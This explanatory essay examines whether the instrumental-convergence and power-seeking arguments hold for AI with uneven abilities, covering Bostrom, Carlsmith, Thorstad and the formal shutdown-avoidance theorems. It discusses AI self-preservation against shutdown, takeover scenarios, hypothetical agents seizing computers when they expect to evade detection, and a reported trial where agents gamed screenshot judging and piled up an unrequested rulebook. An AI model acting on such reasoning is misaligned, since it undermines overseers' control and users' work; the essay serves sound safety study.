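# Instrumental convergence in AI systems with uneven capabilities

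## The power-seeking argument and the problem of uneven ability

The power-seeking argument holds that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources, avoid shutdown and keep their options open, because these things help with almost any goal. Power-seeking here means acting to gain or keep the ability to achieve many possible goals. The argument is one of the main reasons researchers have called such systems dangerous. Its proponents have usually had in mind an agent that is good at everything, but the AI systems of 2026 are far better than people at some skills and worse at others. How much of the argument still holds for systems with such uneven abilities is an open question.

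### Goals and means

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake; an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with something else. Suppose a nurse works extra night shifts to pay for a plane ticket to visit her sister abroad. The visit is roughly her final goal, while the ticket, the money and the shifts are instrumental. If her sister sent her a ticket, she would stop working the extra shifts. A colleague works the same nights to pay for a cello. Their final goals differ, but both want money, and a stranger who knew neither final goal could still have guessed that they would.

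In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers deliberately counteract them. He argued that a system will try to model and improve itself, make its goals explicit and guard them from change, protect itself, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, he warned that a carelessly designed chess robot, his stock example, would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) summarizes the argument: if you want to play good chess, and you can't play while switched off, you should try to stay switched on.

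The talk also describes how a system could become rational enough for this to apply. An agent might prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, burning fuel and gaining nothing by its own standards, and a rival can take its money by selling it each trip in turn. Economic competition and natural selection tend to remove such faults, but only those that a competitor is currently exploiting. Omohundro argued that a system that can rewrite itself will look for all of them. In the limit, it acts like the rational agent of economic theory, weighing each outcome by how likely it is and how much the agent values it. His argument therefore depends heavily on the system being good at finding and repairing its own faults, though it need not start out good at everything else.

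The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its name and its standard wording. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive". Nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, he pointed out, though most people in modern societies have good instrumental reasons to do it. He named five convergent goals, nearly all with qualifications that later retellings tend to lose:

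- Self-preservation. An agent whose goal reaches into the future can usually do more for it by still being there. Software that can copy itself may care little about any one copy.
- Goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals. A future self with other goals would work for those instead. Bostrom thought this in a sense more fundamental than survival.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning and more information lead to better decisions, though an agent with reliable expert advice to hand may not need much of either.
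- Technological perfection, or more efficient ways of turning what the agent has into what it wants, where the gain exceeds the cost of developing and learning them.
- Resource acquisition. Space, time, matter and energy serve almost any goal, provided that the agent has the technology to use them.

He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Together, the two claims lead to the familiar worry that a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi might still have reason to take what people need to live.

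### Why the agent is good at everything

Bostrom reasoned that, other things being equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental value of something. He therefore pictured a superintelligence, for which recognition is nearly certain. This made sense for his purpose, which was to predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its final goal. Such predictions work best when the agent reliably finds the best means to whatever it wants.

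Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general. The single term works for an agent that excels at all of these. But an agent that predicts superbly and plans badly has no single level of intelligence, so it is unclear how the claim that "more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons" applies to it. Bostrom left some room for uneven ability, allowing in passing that even a superintelligent agent might lack full instrumental rationality in some domains. He also noted that agents without easy ways to gather resources, or to turn them into something useful, may often find the effort not worthwhile. In that second case, the weakness removes the agent's reason to seek resources as well as hindering its attempts to get them.

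Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a blog hosted by Utrecht University and an early criticism of the chess robot example, took Omohundro to be making a claim about the kinds of AI that already exist, such as a computer whose goal is to win at chess. The example makes that reading understandable. An ordinary chess program chooses only among legal moves and has no representation of its electricity supply, so it will never act to prevent itself from being unplugged, however well it plays. Part of Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that can, to some degree, foresee the results of their actions and take them into account in their reasoning. The chess program can do this for moves on the board but not for events in the room. Because the condition depends on where a system's abilities lie, making the program stronger at chess would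 not help it foresee those events.

When an agent's abilities are uneven, a weakness in one of them can affect the argument in several ways. It can keep the agent from seeing that more power would help. It can make power useless to the agent, as in Bostrom's case of missing technology. It can leave the agent with a motive to seek power but cause the attempt to fail. It can also make no difference, as colour-blindness would make none to the nurse and her night shifts.

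### The word "jagged"

Researchers described uneven ability in AI decades before they called it "jaggedness". In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that machines could surpass people at some tasks while struggling with others that seem basic, and that high-level reasoning took little computation compared with low-level perception. This became known as Moravec's paradox. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from Moravec to GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could handle complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, and then to a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. That study introduced the term "jagged technological frontier" for the line between tasks that AI could take over and those it could not, which did not match how hard the tasks seemed to people.

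People's abilities are uneven too, so Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a model jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses depart from the usual human pattern. A model that matched that pattern would count as smooth. In what follows, an uneven or jagged system is one that departs markedly from the human pattern, and a system's capability profile is its set of ability levels across distinct skills. Measuring such a profile is a separate problem.

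For some years, the usual examples of a dip in ability were blunders. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* cites a 2025 finding by researchers at Apple that models did substantially worse at arithmetic word problems when the wording included an irrelevant detail, such as that five of Oliver's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. In April 2025, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies entrepreneurship, was already calling the best models "Jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence). In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he explained that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that it often took a human expert to find out where they could be relied on.

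### Peaks and gaps in late 2026

Both have changed since then. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Mollick (2026) recalled in *The Organizational AI Gap* that a few weeks earlier, betting markets had expected a proof in 2035, and one leading mathematician had expected none before 2050. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, with solving two open problems in theoretical physics.

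Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, once speculated that a machine with the goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build computers for the search. The hypothesis has now been proved without such a takeover, which shows that a system can be good enough for Minsky's task without anything like his scenario following. But this is weaker evidence against the power-seeking argument than it may seem, because a mathematician took part in the work and the available computing power was enough. An agent that can reach its goal with what it already has gains little by seeking more.

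*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a series of hard tasks that Mollick gave Fable 5.2 before its release. He defined AGI as matching most human experts on most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and judged that the model "almost" met that definition. From a single prompt, it turned a small USB keyboard into a games console, using the code of two existing apps to work out how to control its lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six games for it that ran the first time. Its shortcomings were no longer simple errors. Asked to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the model built a site, and Mollick found no major mistakes when he checked it with help from other AIs. But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The notes on why a poem's rhythm mattered gave confident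 readings that ignored what Auden himself had said about the poems. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick complained, but it had noticed none of them itself.

The longest trial went further wrong. 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese press account of Mollick's tests, describes how he had teams of Fable agents build 3D worlds in code. They made 328 in two days, of mixed quality, and three teams independently built a cyclone of animals (reindeer, manta rays and storks). Mollick told them to stop building and polish what they had. The agents took this to mean that a new version had to beat the old one on twelve screenshots in a blind vote by AI judges. Teams soon learned to fix whatever showed in the screenshots. The lead agent banned the trick and wrote stricter rules, which by the next morning had become an 84-section manual that Mollick had never asked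 for. Twelve days later it had 204 sections and some 87,500 words, because the agents added a rule for every new problem and never removed one. Daily output dropped from hundreds of worlds to about ten, then climbed back above thirty after Mollick had a separate team of agents review the process.

A research paper from the same trials grew to 182 pages in the same way, with a new analysis added for each criticism and nothing cut. Nearly every project had critics and checkers that found and patched faults. According to 新智元, none of them ever checked whether the work as a whole had grown too long or repetitive.

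This is one user's experience of one model, and Mollick concedes that his own vague instruction started the trouble with the manual. In the Auden case, he could not decide whether he was seeing a difference in taste, his own failure to say what he wanted, or a weakness in the AI. Mowshowitz provides a little outside support, noting that Fable 5.2 trails the cheaper Opus 5.5 on two benchmarks where a judge rates the finished work, though it leads on most others. That comparison is between two AI models, so it doesn't show how far either is from a human expert.

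If Mollick is right, though, the gap is awkward for the power-seeking argument, because telling whether a means still serves its end is a large part of what Bostrom meant by intelligence. In a footnote, he describes an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips and then keeps checking them forever, acquiring more resources for more checks because it has nothing better to do. The manual looks like a small version of that. But Bostrom's agent is right, given its goal, to keep checking, because the checks take nothing away from what it cares about, while the polishing agents were stifling the work they were supposed to improve. A weakness like theirs could make a system miss an instrumental goal that would help it, but it could equally make a system accumulate means long after they had stopped helping. The classic argument neither needs nor describes this kind of over-acquisition. Omohundro's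 account also has a problem, since his machines become rational by finding their own faults, and this model was quick to fix faults but poor at finding them.

### Able, inclined, successful

Another of Mollick's trials involved both capability, which is what a system can do, and propensity, which is what it tends to choose to do. He told Fable to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for twenty minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, settled on a newsletter for equipment sales reps, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments for the first issue. It then started to schedule the work of running the business and asked whether it could begin sending records requests to local governments. The fact that it asked first is slight evidence about its propensity. Mollick stopped the trial before finding out whether it was capable of running the business.

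In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates two claims in Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis: that certain things would help with many goals, and that many agents will therefore pursue them. The first can be true even if the second is false. Thorstad writes that money would help with plenty of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He also identifies a third, much stronger claim: that agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He thinks the full argument for catastrophe needs this claim, along with further premises about who builds such systems and why.

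The "if" matters for uneven systems because trying to gain power and succeeding require different abilities. An agent might copy itself to a server it has no means of paying for, which would be good evidence for the thesis but poor evidence of danger. A lack of power-seeking is harder to interpret. A system that never seeks more than its task requires may have no inclination to, like Thorstad outside the bank, or it may have failed to see what it could gain. Only in the second case would improving its weak skills be enough to change its behaviour without a change in its goals.

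Morris and colleagues offer two opposing guesses about how uneven ability affects risk. A model with superhuman coding ability but little awareness of context might pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the damage. Alternatively, a very uneven system might be a specialist that cannot carry out a complex plan across several domains without people covering its weak areas, and so might pose less risk of escaping control than a system with more even abilities. Both guesses could be right, since they concern different weaknesses. Morris and colleagues leave the question to future experiments.

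Systems can be uneven in different ways, so it is more useful to ask which weaknesses matter than whether uneven systems in general seek power. An agent that gains power as a means to another goal has to see that power would help, be disposed to pursue it, find a plan that works in its actual surroundings, and keep to the plan for long enough. For a system that is far above people at some skills and below them at others, the question is which of its weaknesses, if any, break the argument, and at which of these steps.

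## What each step of the argument requires of an agent

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned the power-seeking argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each premise assumes that the ones before it are true. Thorstad gives them short names:

1. Possibility. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and agentic in the relevant sense.
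2. Incentives. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment Difficulty. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Power-Seeking. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, with effects on the scale of a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Disempowerment. Some of this power-seeking will grow, in total, until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
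6. Catastrophe. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of all six coming true at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%.

Some of these premises depend on the system's abilities far more than others. Catastrophe is a judgement about what humanity would have lost, so it doesn't depend on the system's abilities. Incentives depends on them indirectly, because people will want such systems only if the work they need done requires an agent that plans and understands its situation. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a collection of AI services could do the work instead. For instance, a program might translate better than any human without being a general-purpose agent.

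Alignment Difficulty depends on an agent's skills in two opposite ways. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. He takes this as a sign that systems with a good grasp of human morality are less likely to follow a badly worded goal to the letter. Carlsmith had already granted that advanced systems would understand what people want. He worried that they might not pursue it, since a system that knows what its testers hope to see can also pass their tests while keeping other goals. GPT-4o's answer to a hypothetical question in a chat can't settle whether it would pursue what people want or only knows what they hope to see.

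The Possibility premise only states the abilities. The Power-Seeking and Disempowerment premises are about systems using those abilities. Carlsmith had good reason to separate these two premises, because whether an attempt to gain power succeeds depends on the opposition as well as on the system. He expected the opposition to include better defences than those of 2021, some of them run by other AI systems.

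### "Some set of tasks"

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems with three properties, including advanced capability and agentic planning. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans on some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. A language model that writes a business plan on request is not doing agentic planning unless it chose its words to achieve an objective.

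A system has strategic awareness if the models it uses for planning are good enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power. Roughly, it could predict what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off about as well as a human could. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, counts as an agentic planner but, like the chess program that cannot foresee being unplugged, has no strategic awareness.

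Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability requires a system to excel at only some of the skills that grant power. It does not require human-level AI, superintelligence or AGI. He deliberately set the bar low, accepting that some systems that meet it would pose little threat. He thought a system that excels at one kind of research but not at hacking, persuasion or strategy would be much less dangerous than a generalist and about as useful for curing cancer. But he also thought specialists could be very dangerous, since a system skilled at hacking could copy itself widely and one skilled at manipulation could swing an election. Unevenness among power-granting skills is therefore no objection to his argument. However, the definition also requires both planning and awareness, and superhuman hacking does not make up for lacking either.

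*Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. They are intelligence amplification (raising its own intelligence), strategizing (reaching distant goals against opposition), social manipulation (winning support and escaping human control), hacking (stealing hardware, money and infrastructure), technology research (creating weapons, surveillance or space transport) and economic productivity (earning money to spend on the takeover). A skill counts as a superpower only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. A program that codes better than any living programmer could therefore meet Carlsmith's standard for advanced capability without having any of Bostrom's superpowers.

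Bostrom expected AI systems to have very different skill profiles, but in his takeover scenario this unevenness does not last. An early system becomes good at improving itself, and in doing so may develop whichever superpowers it lacked, before it starts to plan in secret and seek power. (A later section considers whether strong skills can produce missing ones.) He also argued that strength in only a few narrow areas could be enough to take over much of the reachable universe, but this claim was about a "wise singleton", which is patient, careful about existential risks, internally coordinated and without opponents. So he assumed from the start much of what an uneven system might lack. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted the link between intelligence and power more generally. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow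 if the right comparison were an elephant and a mouse.

### When seeking power makes sense for the agent

In 2025 Carlsmith wrote, in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, that some of his earlier work had been too vague about instrumental convergence. He gave three sets of conditions for an AI to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in harmful and unintended ways.

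The agency conditions build on his earlier definition. The system must be able to plan, and its behaviour in the case at hand must come from planning. It must be coherent enough to later carry out the plan it chooses now, which people often fail to do when they resolve to go to the gym. Its search must also include a rogue plan, which it can miss even when it knows enough to find one. For example, a burglar without a conscience might never think of robbing the rich, frail neighbour next door.

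The motivation conditions are that the system cares about some outcome in the world, and about a period long enough to gain power and then use it. If a system has to finish a coding task in ten minutes, breaking into extra computers may take longer than the task. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the time condition more prominence by making long-term goals the first of its five claims.

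The incentive conditions concern whether going rogue is the better choice overall. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under another name. Her decision depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

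Ability affects her decision through *p*, her estimate of the chance of success. Let *S*, *F* and *N* be the values she puts on success (after subtracting what she minds doing to get there), failure and carrying on as normal. If she weighs outcomes by their likelihood, which Carlsmith's framework does not strictly require, she steals when *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* is greater than *N*. When *S* is greater than *F*, this means *p* must exceed (*N* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*). Suppose success is worth 30 to her, normal life 10 and failure −50. She then needs a chance above 75%, so she would not steal at even odds. If failure meant only a locked screen, worth −5, she would need a chance above about 43%.

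That calculation uses her estimate of her hacking skill, not her actual skill. Two AI systems with identical skills and goals could therefore behave differently because one of them misjudges what it can do, and a system's knowledge of its own abilities may be as uneven as the abilities themselves. Classic discussions could mostly ignore this because they imagined a system that could take over the world easily and by many routes. When *p* is close to 1, the possibility of failure has little effect on the decision, and a system with many routes can usually find one that avoids whatever it objects to doing.

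### Thorstad's three claims

Thorstad distinguishes three claims within the instrumental convergence thesis, and they require different amounts of ability from an agent. The claim that certain things would help with many goals, which he calls Goal Realization, requires very little. The agent does not have to notice that power would help or know how to get it. Money, for example, would serve the goals of someone who is asleep. But the agent must be able to use power once it has some.

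Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents will pursue those things, requires more of an agent. The agent has to recognise their value, find a way to get them and act on what it finds. Thorstad points out that many arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit also assume that AI systems are well described as having goals and optimising for them, which may not be obvious. His main objection is about values, though, and would apply even to an agent with no weaknesses.

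Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the most extreme claim, concerns pursuit that would permanently disempower humanity if it succeeded. The claim could be true even of agents with no chance of succeeding, but they must be able to conceive of power on that scale and think it worth trying for. Thorstad observes that hardly any people seek to rule the world, partly because they expect to fail and partly because they don't want to. An AI system with a poor sense of its own limits would not be held back by an expectation of failure, so this weakness could make the claim more likely to hold.

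### Five abilities

Together, these accounts suggest that an agent needs five abilities to gain power as a means to another end. An agent that lacks one of them may never adopt power as an instrumental goal, may have the goal but not act on it, or may act on it and fail. The table leaves out the inclination to seek power because that is a propensity rather than an ability.

| Ability | What happens without it | What this stops |
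|---|---|---|
| Seeing that power would help | The agent never connects money, computing power or staying switched on with its goal | The aim |
| Forming a plan | The agent wants more power but finds no route to it | The attempt, unless power is there for the taking |
| Carrying the plan out | The agent cannot do some step that the plan needs | The success, or the attempt too if it cannot act at all |
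| Keeping to the plan | The agent drops the plan or drifts into other work | The success of anything that takes longer than its persistence lasts |
| Holding what it gained | Others take the power back before the agent has used it | The success |

The exception for planning comes from Carlsmith's observation that most people would not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Similarly, a poor planner may still take what is easy to get.

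The last three rows also assume that the agent does not know about its weakness. If it does know, it will estimate a lower chance of success and may never form the aim. In 2021, Carlsmith wrote that less capable systems would have a harder time getting, keeping and using power, and so would have stronger reasons to cooperate with people. He also thought that the awareness that lets a system see the benefits of power might be closely related to the awareness that lets it avoid getting caught. In that case, the period of clumsy, visible attempts could be short or might never come. In an uneven system, the two kinds of awareness could develop years apart. People would then see more failed attempts, which would be useful as warnings.

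The list may rely too much on how humans do things. Carlsmith warned that claims that an AI will need an ability for a task because people use it for that task have often been wrong. For example, people might once have expected writing complex code to require high-level planning, but when he wrote, it was unclear whether the language models that could do it were planning at all. In an OpenAI experiment he described, simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying unseen, yet they learned to seize the ramps and lock them away before the seekers could use them. Carlsmith was unsure how much planning they did. Training may have given them a habit of controlling resources without any understanding of what the resources were for. If so, the first ability on the list is necessary for power-seeking that an agent works out for itself,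 but training can produce similar behaviour without it.

### Four imagined agents

Suppose an AI system is excellent at coding but misjudges people. It sees that more computing power would speed up its work, finds a flaw in a cloud provider's security and takes over some machines, assuming that nobody will mind or that nobody reads the logs. Its poor judgment of people leaves its aim in place and makes the attempt more likely, because it overestimates its chance of getting away with it. Whether it succeeds depends on how much its plan relies on people. Its poor understanding of the engineers who come looking for it may matter little if it has already copied itself to thousands of machines, but it will probably fail if it needs one of them to approve a payment. Carlsmith noted that a great hacker who writes badly is less of a threat when he seeks power through journalism.

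An agent that plans brilliantly but loses track of its task after an hour can understand exactly why it should gain influence over the next five years and draw up an excellent plan for doing so, but it cannot carry out a plan that long. How much it can do in an hour depends on its speed and skill. Carlsmith made the same point about systems that care only about the near future, saying that even a short time can be enough for a very capable one to do a lot of harm. This agent's best opportunities are quick gains that need no upkeep, such as a stolen password or a copy of itself left running elsewhere, because it will lose anything it has to defend week after week.

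A well-informed strategist with no means of action has the aim and perhaps a plan, but it makes no attempt. It would have to be very isolated, since Carlsmith counts even a system that can only answer questions as an agent, and its answers can influence whoever reads them. If nobody read them, the system would have a spotless record, but an observer could not infer from that record what it would do with a bank account and an internet connection. Unlike the other agents, which would need training or help to overcome their weaknesses, this one needs only to be given access, so its behaviour could change overnight while its skills and goals stayed the same.

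The superhuman persuader with no long-range plans looks the most alarming but fits the argument worst. It has advanced capability in Carlsmith's sense, and it would have one of Bostrom's superpowers if it could out-argue the whole of civilisation. But it considers only the current conversation, so it has little reason to want power that would not help it persuade the person it is talking to now. It might still do great damage if a politician used it to influence an election, or if thousands of people each granted it a small favour during a conversation. In the first case, the politician is the one seeking power. In the second, influence accumulates without anyone seeking it, which the instrumental convergence thesis does not explain.

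### How much ability is enough?

A defender of the argument can say that an uneven system had enough ability at the right skills if it seeks power, and too little if it never does. Because this explanation fits either result, it doesn't predict whether a system will seek power. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* similarly objects that Bostrom's book switches between several meanings of "intelligence", only one of which is skill at prediction and planning.

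Carlsmith's own admissions strengthen the objection. He called his standard for advanced capability imprecise, noted that the tasks that bring power can change with technology and society, and doubted that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. He also wrote that he had tried to build the prediction of power-seeking into his definitions of planning and awareness. To the extent that he succeeded, the claim that a strategically aware planner will tend to seek power when that serves its goals is close to true by definition.

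The best reply is to give up the single threshold and say in advance which ability matters for which result. Suppose researchers give a system a task with too little computing time, and leave a way of getting more within reach. Before the trial, they can check separately whether the system can explain what extra time would do for the task, whether it can write a workable plan for getting it, whether it can perform each step on instruction, and how long it works before losing track. They can then use the results to make predictions that could turn out wrong. A system that fails only the check on performing the steps, and doesn't know that it can't perform them, should try to get more time and fail. One that cannot explain what the extra time is for should not try. If a system passes every check, has something to gain and still leaves the extra time alone, that counts against Goal Pursuit,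 at least for systems like it. Researchers could then test whether a scruple held it back by telling it that it may take the extra time.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's strategic awareness with a narrower precondition, that a system knows it is an AI and can tell whether it is in training or in use. Carlsmith's 2025 essay calls power-seeking "easy" when an attempt would very probably succeed. This gives the word "enough" a definite meaning against a particular set of defences, but not in general.

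The reply has two weak points. It assumes that researchers can measure these abilities separately, which may not be possible if the abilities rise and fall together. It also works for extra computing time on a test server but not for control of a country, because nobody can run a trial of the latter. Claims about the larger case have to be extrapolated from smaller ones, so the charge of vagueness still partly applies to them.

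## Power in the formal theorems

The power-seeking argument does not specify how capable an agent must be for the argument to apply. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, avoided that question by studying an agent that never makes a mistake. They considered every goal the agent might have in a given environment and proved that, under certain conditions, most of those goals favour keeping options open. According to Thorstad, most later power-seeking theorems build on their model.

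### Two rooms and an off switch

The setting is a Markov decision process, a formal model of choice. At each step, the agent is in some state and takes an action. The probability of each possible next state is fixed and depends only on the current state and action. Each state has a reward, a number the agent collects each time it is in that state. Together, the rewards represent the agent's final goal.

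Turner and colleagues' running example has eight states, illustrated here with furniture. A robot begins at Start, where it can switch itself off permanently, go left or go right. Going left or right takes it through a doorway into a room, and it can never come back. The right room has a red chair and a blue chair, and the robot can stay in either or move between them. The left room has one chair and a ladder. The robot can stay in the chair, but if it climbs the ladder, it has to return to the chair on its next move.

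A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action in each state. To compare policies, we also need the discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot switches itself off at once. It spends one step at Start and the rest of time in Off, so its discounted visits to Off are 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9. If it goes to the red chair and stays there, its discounted visits are 1 to Start, 0.9 to the right doorway and 8.1 to the chair. Turner and colleagues call such a list a visit distribution. The value of a policy is the sum of each state's discounted visits multiplied by its reward. An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

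Some rewards make shutdown the best choice. In Thorstad's example, the robot's rewards are 3 for Off, 2 each for the left chair and the ladder, 1 each for the two right-hand chairs, and 0 for everything else. Switching off is then worth 9 × 3 = 27, the left room 8.1 × 2 = 16.2, and the right room 8.1, so the robot shuts down immediately. But if Off and the blue chair swap rewards, the robot goes right, and if Off and the left chair swap rewards, it goes left. The rooms and the switch are the same in all three cases, so whether the robot avoids shutdown depends on its rewards. A general claim about shutdown therefore has to be about how many sets of rewards favour shutdown.

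### A definition of power

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They define the power of a state *s* as follows:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of the state, meaning the total discounted reward that an optimal policy would collect from there.
- R(s) is the reward for being in the state now. The agent can no longer affect it, so the formula takes it away.
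- (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into an average per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.
- E stands for the average over all the goals that the agent might have, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Off then has a power of 1/2, because a robot stuck there receives the same reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2. A chair in the right room has a power of 2/3, because the robot can choose the better of two chairs, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3. The left chair falls in between, at about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because a robot that prefers the ladder can be on it only every other step.

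These figures depend on the assumption about rewards. If Off were the only state that ever carried a reward, it would have more power than any other state. Turner and colleagues wanted a claim that would hold regardless of what people believed about the agent's goals, so their theorems concern "most" goals.

### Shuffling the rewards

If we exchange the left chair with the red chair, the ladder with the blue chair, and the left doorway with the right one, everything the robot could do in the left room becomes something it can do in the right room. In Turner and colleagues' terms, the options on the right contain a copy of the options on the left. The reverse is not true, because the robot can stay in the blue chair but not on the ladder.

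To compare goals without favouring any of them, the theorems use a list of rewards, one for each state, and consider every way of rearranging those rewards among the states. A claim holds for "most" goals if, whatever the starting list, at least as many of these rearrangements agree with the claim as disagree with it. If we are unsure of the agent's goal, we can apply the same procedure to a probability distribution over rewards.

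The proof pairs each rearrangement of the rewards that favours going left with its own rearrangement that favours going right. If a set of rewards makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards between the two rooms makes going right strictly better, because the robot can copy on the right whatever it would have done on the left. At least as many rearrangements therefore favour right as favour left.

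There are 1,680 ways to arrange Thorstad's eight numbers. For a robot that maximises its long-run average reward, the right room beats the left in 894 of them, loses in 586 and ties in 200. The right room beats Off in 1,020 and loses to it in 470. Off beats both rooms in 321, or just under a fifth. However, "most" can be weaker than it sounds, because Turner and colleagues' definition is met even when equal numbers of arrangements favour each option. For example, if one state has a reward of 1 and the other seven have 0, three of the eight possible positions for the 1 favour going left and three favour going right.

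This method gives two main results. First, a state whose options contain a copy of another state's options has at least as much power as that state for most goals. Second, an action that opens up a larger set of options, in the same sense, tends both to seek power and to be optimal. Both results hold for every discount factor. The second also depends on the one-way doors, because it requires that the robot cannot return to Start after going left and has no other way into the rooms.

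Shutdown needs a separate argument. The robot reaches Off in one step but has to pass through a doorway to reach a chair, so Off is not quite a miniature copy of a room. Turner and colleagues therefore considered agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, because a single step in a doorway does not affect that average. They proved that such agents tend not to end up in any given resting place when there are others. A robot might still pass through a room without staying there, but it cannot leave Off, so an agent that tends not to end up in Off must also tend not to enter it. Their example is the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts can kill the player. If the player survives, thousands of other outcomes remain within reach, so most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's real score.

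Optimal agents do not seek power by definition, as an example from Turner and colleagues shows. Going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3. Going north leaves open every place where the agent could finally settle after going north-east, and at least one more. But with random rewards, north-east is the optimal move two times out of three, because the extra option is only a detour for most goals.

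### Shortsighted and farsighted robots

Changing the discount factor can reverse the robot's choice even if its rewards stay the same. The table gives the value of each move from Start for Thorstad's rewards and for the two swaps.

| Rewards | γ | Switch off | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad's original | 0.9 | **27** | 16.2 | 8.1 |
| Thorstad's original | 0.2 | **0.75** | 0.10 | 0.05 |
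| Off and blue chair swapped | 0.9 | 9 | 16.2 | **24.3** |
| Off and blue chair swapped | 0.2 | **0.25** | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Off and left chair swapped | 0.9 | 18 | **24.3** | 8.1 |
| Off and left chair swapped | 0.2 | **0.50** | 0.15 | 0.05 |

After the swap with the blue chair, that chair gives three times as much reward per step as Off. The robot goes right only if γ is above 1/3, because Off gives a reward on the next step and the doorway gives none. With γ at 0.2, for example, the robot switches itself off. After the swap with the left chair, the robot gives up an immediate reward of 2 for a reward of 3 one step later only if γ is above 2/3.

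A completely shortsighted robot looks only at the next state, and Off is one of its three options. Of the 1,680 arrangements, 470 make Off strictly the best next step, 470 favour the left doorway and 470 the right, with ties in the rest. Such a robot has no particular tendency to avoid shutdown. That tendency appears only when the robot gives enough weight to the states beyond the doorways. When it cares only about the long run, Off is best in 321 arrangements, down from 470.

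### Where perfect ability comes in

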